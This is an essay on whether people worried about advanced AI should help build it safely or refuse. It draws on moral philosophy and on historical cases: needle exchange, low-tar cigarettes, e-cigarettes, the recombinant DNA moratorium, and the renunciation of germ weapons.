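# Harm reduction or abstention: whether to help build risky AI safely or refuse to build it

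## The two stances and how to compare them

People who think a technology is dangerous and have the skill to work on it can respond in two broad ways. Harm reduction means accepting that a risky activity will go on and working to make it less harmful, from inside or alongside it. Abstention means refusing to take part, often while calling for a pause or a ban. The term harm reduction comes from public health, where workers gave clean needles to people who would inject drugs with or without them. Biologists, arms campaigners and advisers to police suppliers have all faced the same choice, and it now divides people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe still work for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026 the disagreement became an open argument over whether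 these employees should quit.

American architects went through a smaller version of it. In 2003 Raphael Sperry, the founder of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, launched a campaign that ended in 2020, when the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes the objection Sperry had to overcome, that if humane architects walk away, people who care less about human rights will draw the plans. Sperry and his colleagues replied that the quality of a prison's design is secondary when the people inside should not be there. Both claims can be true, because the objection is about who designs the next cell block and the reply is about whether anyone should build it. This is one reason the two sides in such disputes so often talk past each other.

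### A range of positions

Few people take either stance in its pure form. An engineer can build the technology and add safeguards. An expert can advise the builders without building anything, which still gives them the benefit of the expert's judgement and reputation. A company can sell the technology but set a red line, a use or level of danger that it says it will not accept on any terms. Others refuse to build it, and some of them campaign to ban anyone from building it.

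Refusals can also be small. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, defines refusal as the act of saying "no". One of its examples is a group of Amazon drivers who kept their jobs but put stickers over the AI-powered cameras that watched them.

Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, changed position midway through a team project to improve the algorithms that recommend whether a defendant should go free before trial, according to Prospect. Community organisers persuaded Barabas that even a better algorithm would make the team complicit in how society characterises people in custody and in the harm that American prisons do. The team then used its method to assess judges instead, building a tool that measured the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer and organiser in Illinois, says the rule for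 such choices should be to shrink the system as far as possible now, even without the power to end it. Under that rule, an abolitionist can accept some harm reduction, but not the kind that helps the system run more smoothly.

A researcher can also hold both stances at once. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), a paper on AI systems that act with growing independence, points out that a researcher can campaign to ban a system while studying how to limit its damage in case the campaign fails. The paper concedes that such research may make the system seem inevitable and give companies a reason to deploy it, and recommends careful framing as the remedy. Framing may well help make the system seem less inevitable, but it does much less to reduce the incentive to deploy, because a company can rely on a safeguard to justify releasing a product however modestly the safeguard's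 inventor described it.

The effect of a refusal depends heavily on who refuses. When one engineer leaves, the employer can usually hire another. A unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops whatever the others do, removes a whole team and its budget from the field, along with any influence the team had over its rivals. A coordinated pause, in which several developers or countries stop together by agreement or by law, leaves nobody inside the agreement to take over the work. (Pacing is a milder measure that slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can catch up.) An engineer can therefore consistently want a coordinated pause and keep working until one happens. Critics who call this hypocrisy need to show that the engineer's staying makes the pause less likely.

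### The chemist and the keener rival

Most defences of taking part rest on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) measures a worker's difference by subtracting what the replacement would have achieved from what the worker achieves. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next candidate would have saved nine, the worker's own difference is one life a week. The same calculation can make harmful work look harmless. On this reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company leaves other people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with that engineer than with the replacement.

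Bernard Williams describes a hard case for anyone who wants to refuse in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist dislikes them too, but replies that the laboratory will continue its work either way. If George declines, the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

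The older chemist makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that George's refusal would change nothing, since the laboratory will fill the post anyway. The second is that refusal would make things worse, because the rival is more zealous. People who join AI companies for the sake of safety usually need the second, stronger claim, that they are better than whoever would otherwise have the job. The older chemist also overlooks that the rival could still work elsewhere in the field. If other weapons laboratories are hiring, George's acceptance may mean that two chemists work on weapons instead of one. Replaceability is most plausible where posts are scarce and candidates plentiful, and less plausible in a fast-growing industry that is short of talent.

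Williams thinks that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for happiness, plainly implies that George should take the job, and he thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. He does not dispute the forecast about the rival. For anyone who judges acts only by their outcomes, Williams writes, "all causal connexions are on the same level", so it cannot matter in itself whether the weapons come from George's work or the rival's.

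According to Williams, this leaves out that George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment on which a person may build a life, rather than one preference among others. Williams gives the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as an example of such a commitment. If a theory requires George to set it aside because someone else's ambitions have changed which choice gives the best result, it makes him a channel between other people's projects and that result. In this sense, Williams calls the demand an attack on George's integrity. The objection does not depend on George feeling bad, and Williams says that his distaste would carry very little weight if it were only an unpleasant feeling.

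Williams also tells a second story, in which a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so, and he admits that his remarks about integrity do not by themselves settle practical dilemmas. Much therefore depends on which story an AI researcher's situation more closely resembles. The number of lives at stake makes it more like Jim's, but the researcher, unlike Jim, hasn't been told exactly what each choice will bring. Williams also set aside any effect that George's example might have on others, because George "is not in a sufficiently public situation". That reason doesn't apply to a well-known scientist, or to a company whose name appears in newspapers and parliamentary hearings.

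### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) accepts that outcomes should decide the question, and asks whether the weapons scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, is sound on those terms. Something must be wrong with it as a general justification, because it would equally excuse a hired killer or an overseer at a concentration camp, who could also be replaced.

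Glover begins with the weaker argument, that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, leaving a hundred villagers hungry. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility. By this principle, an engineer on a staff of thousands is still responsible for a share of any such harm the staff causes together.

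The principle does not answer the argument that a substitute would do exactly the same work. Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not answer it either. Fully described, the act is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, the result would be no worse. If the act is described less fully, the question can lead to disastrous choices. For example, a state in a balance of deterrence might reason that everyone ought to disarm, disarm alone, and be destroyed. A unilateral pause faces the same difficulty, although people dispute how closely AI companies resemble hostile nuclear powers.

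Glover relies more on side effects. A scientist who turns the job down is free to look for more useful research, while taking it would raise the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him. A rival who missed out on the job would only have complained about the job market. Refusing on principle also does a little for the moral climate of science and leaves the scientist free to criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers someone who accepts the post intending to work as slowly as possible without being fired. That person would have to keep up a lie for years, and Glover doubts that anyone can confine the habit of deceiving people to one part of life.

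Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Resignations might work the same way, each one making the next easier, but Glover warns that it is very hard to know where a spiral begins or how fast it will run. He also concedes that side effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have no good reason to refuse, while someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could change a great deal by refusing. Glover replies to Williams that when side effects don't justify refusing, a person who refuses in order to keep clean hands will probably leave other people worse off. He thinks we may admire that person's character and still judge the refusal a mistake.

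The two philosophers may well agree about George, though for different reasons. They disagree about a case where everyone is sure that refusing will make things worse. People who work on AI seldom have that certainty, so Glover's list of side effects is the more useful guide to most of their decisions. MacAskill's position is also more cautious than the subtraction suggests. The 2013 paper defends merely controversial careers as a way to earn money for good causes, but rejects reprehensible ones such as contract killing. MacAskill (2017) argues in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* that taking a job that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater.

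### Degrees of complicity, exit and voice

If George takes the job and does slow the research down, he has still helped a weapons laboratory. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin hold that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing is wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. In a précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another person's wrong. They count people who plan and carry out the wrong together as more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it, and people whose involvement has no causal effect as less than complicit.

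Between those limits, complicity has degrees. It depends on how close the contribution is to the wrong, how easily the contributor could reverse it and how often it recurs. An outside adviser who can withdraw next month is therefore less complicit than an engineer whose methods the company will keep for good. For Lepora and Goodin, contributing knowingly is enough for complicity, even without sharing the wrongdoer's aims, though they judge those who do share the aims more harshly. Their "only way" condition is also demanding, since a safety researcher who could do the same work at a university or a government institute does not meet it. All of this assumes that building the technology is wrong, which many people inside the AI companies deny.

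The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and press for change, which he calls voice. Voice carries more weight when managers believe the speaker might leave, but if the most critical members leave early, the organisation loses the people most likely to speak. Hirschman also described how officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became its licensed dissenters, whose colleagues expected their objections and didn't have to act on them. Someone who stays to prevent worse also has a stronger reason to stay as the organisation's conduct deteriorates. One protection against this is to plan in advance to leave at a stated point.

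### Four questions and a break-even test

These arguments reduce to four questions that can be asked about any actual case. Would the project have gone ahead anyway? Did taking part make it safer? Did taking part speed it up or make it respectable? What was gained or lost by refusing? The third question covers two effects, and a company can cause either without the other. Acceleration means making a risky technology arrive sooner than it would have without the participant. Legitimation means making a risky activity more acceptable to the public, staff or lawmakers by taking part in it or approving safeguards for it.

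A simple inequality shows how the answers fit together. Taking part lowers the overall risk if

s × h > c × d + q × v

The left side is the safety the participant adds. The right side is the harm from acceleration (c × d) and from weaker prospects for regulation (q × v). The values below are invented for illustration, and a "point" is one percentage point of risk.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
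|---|---|---|
| h | Risk if others build the thing without the participant | 20% |
| s | Share of that risk which the participant removes | 15% |
| d | Years by which the participant brings the thing forward | 1 year |
| c | Risk added by each lost year | 2 points |
| q | Fall that the participant causes in the chance of binding rules | 5% |
| v | Risk that such rules would remove | 10 points |

With these numbers the participant removes 15% of a 20% risk, or 3 points. Acceleration adds back 2 points and the weaker prospect of rules adds half a point, so taking part lowers the risk by half a point overall. Abstaining becomes the better choice if the participant brings the technology forward by more than a year and a quarter, removes less than 12.5% of the risk, or lowers the chance of binding rules by more than 10%. Nobody can measure any of these quantities that precisely, so two informed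 people could easily reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

Replaceability affects every term that describes the participant's own effect, whether benefit or harm. A company that says rivals would have reached the same capabilities on the same date is claiming that d is zero. It should then ask whether those rivals would also have developed the same safeguards, in which case s is zero as well. If it claims full credit for the safety work and accepts no blame for the speed, it has to explain why competitors could match its capabilities but not its safeguards. Part of s may lie outside the company, because its safer practices may push competitors to adopt them. Its supporters call this hope a race to the top.

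The value of q depends on which kind of refusal was open to the participant. Staying may lower the chance of binding rules considerably if a public resignation would have persuaded legislators to act, but it may have no effect if the alternative was to resign quietly.

The verdict need not depend mainly on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk is twice as high, each lost year probably does twice as much harm and good rules would probably remove twice as much risk, so both sides of the inequality double. This may be why people who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether to help build it. They differ over s, d and q, which concern the effects of their own conduct, so they are not neutral judges. Someone with a salary and shares at stake has a motive to estimate s high and d low, while someone who has already resigned has a motive to do the reverse.

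Some considerations can't be expressed as values in the inequality. A person may have a duty not to help build something that could kill people, whatever the net effect of helping. MacAskill discusses the standard example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy person for their organs, which most people think is wrong. He argues that taking a controversial job is different if everyone it supposedly harms is better off than they would be if someone else had taken it. That condition is hard to meet in AI, because a participant who lowers the overall risk but brings it forward by a year exposes some people to a danger they might not have lived to see.

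The inequality also leaves out integrity, since it has no term for George's commitment, and Williams would object to adding one. It leaves out consent as well. Staff and investors at an AI company have chosen to run the risk and stand to profit from it, but most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have had no say, and lowering the total risk does not mean they have agreed to it.

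## Clean needles and low-tar cigarettes

Health officials have backed both needle exchange and low-tar cigarettes as forms of harm reduction. Needle exchange appears to have prevented many HIV infections, but low-tar cigarettes gave smokers little or no protection and probably persuaded some who might have quit to keep smoking.

### Needle exchange

HIV spreads easily between people who share a syringe, and people share when clean syringes are hard to get. When doctors first saw AIDS among people who inject drugs, in 1981, almost all US states had criminal laws that hindered supplying them with clean equipment (Bramson, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 2015, *State laws, syringe exchange, and HIV among persons who inject drugs*). In 1984 a drug users' group in Amsterdam began swapping used needles for sterile ones, at first to stop hepatitis B. Australia opened its first public programme in Sydney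 in 1986 and extended it nationally in 1988.

Opponents of needle exchanges object that a government which hands out needles condones drug use. Part of this objection is moral, and no study could settle it. The rest is a prediction that exchanges will lead more people to start injecting, or fewer to stop, because injecting has become less dangerous and the state seems to accept it.

Most of the evidence on needle exchanges and HIV is observational, because researchers cannot reasonably assign drug users to go without clean needles. Aspinall and colleagues (2014), in *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission*, pooled 12 such studies covering at least 12,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). People exposed to a needle programme had about two-thirds the HIV risk of people who were not (pooled effect 0.66, 95% confidence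 interval 0.43 to 1.01). Because the interval includes 1, this result alone does not quite rule out that the programmes had no effect. In the six better studies, the risk was 58% lower (pooled effect 0.42, interval 0.22 to 0.81). The larger benefit in these studies makes it less likely that poor methods explain the result. Aspinall and colleagues add that other services probably contributed to the reduction.

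A newer overview of 33 systematic reviews, *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, finds that needle exchanges roughly halve the sharing of equipment and probably reduce HIV and hepatitis C infections by 10 to 40%. The likely reduction in infections was larger, at 50 to 60%, for treatment with a prescribed opioid such as methadone, and the two worked especially well together. By one estimate, Australia's national programme had prevented about 25,000 HIV infections by 2000. That figure depends on a guess at how many people would have been infected without the programme, but people who inject drugs now account for only 1.6% of the country's new HIV diagnoses, according to *Molecular epidemiology to aid virtual elimination of HIV transmission in Australia*.

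In 1998 Donna Shalala, then the US health secretary, announced that research had shown that needle exchanges reduce HIV transmission and do not encourage illegal drug use. *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction*, by the economist Analisa Packham (2022), compares US counties where an exchange opened with counties where none did. It found that exchanges lowered HIV rates by up to 18%, but that deaths and hospital admissions involving opioids rose. Fentanyl was spreading through the drug supply during the years Packham studied, so it is hard to tell whether the exchanges caused the rise. Still, the result supports the objection more than earlier research did, and it suggests that an exchange without treatment may do more harm than good in some places.

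US funding policy has followed politics more closely than evidence. Congress barred federal money for needle exchange in 1988, and the Clinton administration kept the ban even after Shalala's announcement. Congress lifted it in 2009, restored it two years later, and relaxed it at the end of 2015, after an HIV outbreak among people injecting opioids in rural Indiana. From then on, federal grants could pay for staff and premises, but not for needles. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency that funds addiction services to stop supporting harm reduction efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use".

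The first of these bans shows roughly how much harm refusal can do. It kept the government from assisting drug use, but people went on injecting. Peter Lurie and Ernest Drucker (1997), in *An opportunity lost*, estimated that a national needle exchange programme would have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 HIV infections in the United States from 1987 to 1995.

### Low-tar cigarettes

In the early 1950s, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs. Many smokers quit, but most were addicted and did not. If tar caused the cancer, less tar should mean less cancer, and in 1966 the US Public Health Service said the evidence strongly suggested this. Manufacturers had already begun adding filters.

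The National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, went further and tried to develop a less hazardous cigarette. Its programme ran from 1967 to 1980 and included tobacco industry scientists, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts*. From 1968 company representatives joined government scientists on the Tobacco Working Group, which planned the work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a similar effort on tooth decay, reports that the Institute invited the companies because officials assumed they were interested in promoting safer cigarettes. Officials also thought the companies had expertise the Institute lacked and would have to manufacture any new design. They were right about the companies' expertise and manufacturing role, but misjudged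 their interest in promoting safer cigarettes.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, adopted a test to compare cigarettes, in which a machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. Industry researchers had chosen those puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13. By this test, the tar in the average American cigarette fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12 in 1997.

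Much of that fall came from small holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers easily covered them with their lips or fingers. Some manufacturers also seem to have lengthened the paper wrapped around the filter, which made the machine stop sooner, though a person could still smoke the tobacco underneath. The tobacco itself had changed much less than the labels implied. Brands that tested at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained 8.7 to 11.2 milligrams, when the average for American brands was 10.2.

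People addicted to nicotine adjust how they smoke until they get their usual dose, which researchers call compensation. They take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, block the filter's ventilation holes or smoke more cigarettes. Because smoke carries tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, smokers who get their usual dose of nicotine also get about their usual amount of tar. Burns and Benowitz (2001) conclude in *Public Health Implications of Changes in Cigarette Design and Marketing*, the monograph's opening chapter, that people who switch brands by choice appear to compensate completely.

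By 1979 the US surgeon general was warning that smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes might smoke more or inhale more deeply. Burns and Benowitz cite a 1961 industry memo as evidence that manufacturers already expected smokers to compensate, and a 1975 memo on tests in which Marlboro Lights and regular Marlboros delivered the same tar and nicotine to real smokers. Manufacturers found that smokers abandoned brands that really did cut the dose, so they developed cigarettes that scored low in machine tests but still gave smokers a full dose.

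The companies' files also describe filters and catalysts that might have removed some of the poisons in smoke. None of this work led to a cigarette with proven health benefits. To advertise one cigarette as safer, a company would have had to admit that its others were dangerous, and the companies were publicly denying that smoking caused any disease. Gio Gori, a former deputy director of a division at the Institute, still insisted in *Less Hazardous Smokes* that manufacturers could make less and less hazardous cigarettes. The unused designs suggest that he may have been right about the engineering, but the Institute had no power to make companies sell safer cigarettes instead of ones that merely reassured smokers.

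Several studies found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes, but Burns and Benowitz give two reasons to distrust those comparisons. People who choose a low-tar brand for their health may also be more likely to cut down or quit later. And many of the studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if switching leads people to smoke more. The American Cancer Society ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. After taking account of how much and how long people had smoked, it found a higher risk of lung cancer among smokers in the later study, even though their cigarettes had much lower tar ratings. Monograph 13 finds no evidence that fifty years of design changes had benefited public health, and its preface suggests that low-tar brands may be partly responsible for the increase in lung cancer among long-term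 smokers who switched to them.

The greater damage may have come from people who switched when they would otherwise have quit. *Tobacco Harm Reduction* (Hatsukami and Carroll, 2020) quotes an advertisement in which a smoker explains, "I decided to quit or smoke True. I smoke True." Another advertisement announced that a US government report had ranked Carlton lowest, directly using an official measurement to legitimize the product. The companies had started selling filtered cigarettes before the Tobacco Working Group existed and would surely have continued without it, so the government scientists probably did little to bring the product to market sooner. But they and other health officials made it easier to believe that smokers had a safe alternative to quitting.

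In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major tobacco companies liable for civil racketeering. She concluded that they had known for decades that "light" and "low tar" cigarettes brought no health benefit, and had deceived the public into treating them as an alternative to quitting. She ordered the companies to remove those words from their packs, and an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. Federal regulators prohibited such labels in 2010. The companies also had to publish corrections, but these appeared only in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Manufacturers switched to silver and gold packs and words such as "smooth", which Hatsukami and Carroll say still mislead smokers.

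### E-cigarettes and an industry-funded foundation

The British researcher Michael Russell wrote that "people smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar." Low-tar cigarettes failed because smokers still got tar with their nicotine. Products that deliver nicotine without burning tobacco can avoid this. In Sweden, many men switched from cigarettes to snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, and Hatsukami and Carroll report that lung cancer and heart attacks among Swedish men declined as smoking did. Snus is not safe, but most of the European Union bans it while allowing the sale of cigarettes.

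E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, have much better trial evidence than low-tar cigarettes ever had. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, updated *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026. The review covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 in 100 who use patches or gum and 5 in 100 who have only counselling or no help. The reviewers are confident that e-cigarettes work better than patches and gum, based on 11 studies of 4,114 people. They are less sure about the comparison with counselling or no help, because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

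The gain is modest, since at least 90 of the 100 do not succeed. The pharmacist Darush Attar-Zadeh points out in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) that the trials do not show that vaping beats a patch combined with a faster-acting nicotine product. The reviewers found no evidence of more serious harm from e-cigarettes, though they want longer studies.

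The main evidence on the other side concerns teenagers. The share of American high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, according to the National Youth Tobacco Survey, and more than half of young users usually vaped JUUL, a brand with a high concentration of nicotine. By 2024 the share had dropped to 7.8%. Critics fear that vaping leads teenagers to cigarettes, and young people who vape are more likely to smoke later. But the same personality or surroundings might explain both habits, and fewer than 2% of high-school students smoked cigarettes in 2024. A large gateway effect is hard to reconcile with so low a rate, but vaping still harms teenagers who become addicted to it and would otherwise never have used nicotine.

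Smokers used to believe, wrongly, that light cigarettes were safer. Public opinion now seems to err in the opposite direction. In a 2026 survey by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking, a belief that may discourage smokers from switching. Researchers agree on more than the public debate suggests. Hatsukami and Carroll describe meetings in 2013 and 2014 where tobacco specialists accepted that some nicotine products are much less harmful than others, but could not agree on policy. They differed over whether helping adult smokers was worth the risk of addicting a new generation.

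The dispute became more bitter when a cigarette company offered to pay for the research. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Yach argued that about a billion people still smoked, that existing policies worked too slowly, and that the foundation's rules kept it independent of its donor. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. The deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada also turned down its money.

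These critics had the tobacco industry in mind. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts how tobacco companies spent decades funding research that denied the dangers of smoking, until a legal settlement in 1998 dissolved three of their research bodies. Philip Morris International continued to sell cigarettes while it funded a foundation that worked on ending smoking. It gave a final grant in 2023, and the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking the next year.

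Most scientists were probably right to refuse this money, because they could study the same questions without it. Cancer Research UK and the US National Institutes of Health, for instance, helped to pay for Cochrane's review. This made it hard to meet Lepora and Goodin's condition that complicity must be the only way to achieve the greater good. Taking the grant also made a researcher's correct findings easier to dismiss. The Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science* describes the industry's talk of harm reduction as a business strategy. That may well be true of the companies' motives, but it doesn't affect whether a smoker who switches will live longer.

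### Profit, proxies and quitting

Profit is the most obvious difference between the two original cases. People who run needle exchanges do not sell drugs, whereas cigarette makers earned more when a smoker switched brands than when that smoker quit. Yet companies also profit from snus and e-cigarettes, which do seem to reduce harm, and the government scientists on the Tobacco Working Group had no stake in cigarette sales but still backed an idea that failed. Profit mattered mainly because the manufacturers controlled the design of the cigarette and knew things about it that their partners did not. Working with a company that hides so much is dangerous even for people who honestly want to reduce harm.

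What people chose to measure explains more. Researchers judged needle exchange largely by HIV infections, and officials judged cigarettes by the tar that a machine collected. Tar readings made sense as a proxy when most cigarettes were much alike, but they stopped tracking the dose once companies designed cigarettes around the test. The labels could even reward a trivial change, since a brand that went from 16 milligrams of tar to 15 would count as "low tar". (Some tests of AI safety have a related weakness, because a model's score rises when the model simply becomes more capable.)

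Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so officials in the 1960s could not wait for death counts. But they could have asked sooner for measurements from smokers instead of machines. In 1983 Benowitz and other researchers tested smokers' blood for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, and found that people who smoked low-yield brands took in no less nicotine than other smokers. E-cigarette trials usually measure whether people have gone six months without smoking. That is also a proxy for health, but a far better one, because a great deal of evidence shows that quitting prevents disease.

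Burns and Benowitz want clear scientific proof before anyone tells smokers that a product is less harmful, because addicted people will seize on any promise that lets them continue. That rule is sensible for cigarettes, but if health workers had applied it to needles in 1986, they would have waited years while HIV spread. The cases differ because many smokers were thinking about quitting, and the companies aimed low-tar brands at them, while few people who injected drugs would have stopped for lack of a clean needle.

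Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that quitting removes 60% of a smoker's extra risk of disease, that a new product removes a share r of it, and that 100 smokers switch to the product. If n of them would otherwise have quit, the product lowers the group's total risk only if

100 × r > n × 60%

A product that removes 10% of the extra risk does more harm than good if 17 or more of the 100 would have quit. If it removes 50%, the threshold rises to 84. Low-tar cigarettes removed roughly none of the risk, so they did net harm if even one person would otherwise have quit. This is the same break-even test as before, and it also shows why people who accept the same evidence disagree about e-cigarettes. E-cigarettes can greatly benefit an adult who has failed to quit several times, but they can only harm a teenager who would never have smoked.

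Hatsukami and Carroll favour a legal limit on nicotine in cigarettes. Governments would set a date after which no cigarette could contain more than about a twentieth of the usual amount, and adults could still buy less harmful sources of nicotine. One projection for the United States suggests that this could prevent 8.5 million deaths from smoking by 2100. No company is likely to adopt the limit alone, because smokers have shown that they will leave a brand that really cuts their nicotine. The limit would have to apply to every manufacturer at once, and a black market might still supply some smokers who wanted the old cigarettes.

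## Biologists who stopped: recombinant DNA, germ weapons and mirror life

Unlike cigarette companies, biologists have halted promising work before any law required it. Scientists worldwide observed a halt on some gene-splicing experiments for the few months it lasted. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American germ weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision helped produce a treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Scientists who once hoped to build mirror-image bacteria have given up that goal, though nobody could have built them yet.

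### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put the joined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium E. coli, which copied it. Some strains of E. coli live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so nobody could be sure where a new gene would end up. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give E. coli DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the experiment in 1971 after a colleague objected.

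Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and *Science* published the group's letter on 26 July. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and had more to lose from a halt than most.

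The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the halt with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using strains of E. coli too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying genes from the most dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, turned these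 ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The feared hazards did not appear, and the NIH began to loosen the rules in 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The halt held partly because few laboratories could do the work. Their leaders knew one another and depended on the same few public funders and journals, so a scientist who ignored the halt risked losing money and standing. The halt was also narrow, leaving most experiments with recombinant DNA unrestricted, and it was short. Berg's group asked for an international meeting early the following year, so a laboratory that waited would lose a few months, as would its rivals.

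The signers had also said that the halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, and they asked the NIH to set up a committee to work on both. This made the halt easier to accept, because researchers could see that somebody was working to end it. The scientists abstained briefly to work out how to continue safely, and then practised harm reduction. That makes the episode an awkward precedent for either side of the argument about AI, although campaigners for an AI pause often appeal to Asilomar.

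That sequence also let scientists keep control. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "the potential biohazards of this work". The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Berg later explained that this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in under four days. But it also turned a public question about how to use a powerful technology into a technical question about laboratory safety, and the experts on that were the people who wanted to do the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the halt and then to lift it.

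Outsiders turned out to be less hostile than many researchers feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, partly because scientists could point to the NIH guidelines as proof that they were already managing the risk. The guidelines thus helped legitimize the research, which did little damage because the hazard proved small. Had the hazard been real, the guidelines would have left a serious gap, because they bound scientists with NIH grants but not private companies.

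### Germ weapons

The United States had been developing germ weapons since 1943. Its military doctrine treated them as a deterrent, to be used in reply to a germ attack. Early in 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the programme, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. President Richard Nixon said in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that the programme had not been reviewed for more than 15 years. In that statement, made on 25 November, he renounced biological weapons entirely and limited the programme to defensive research. The army then destroyed its stocks.

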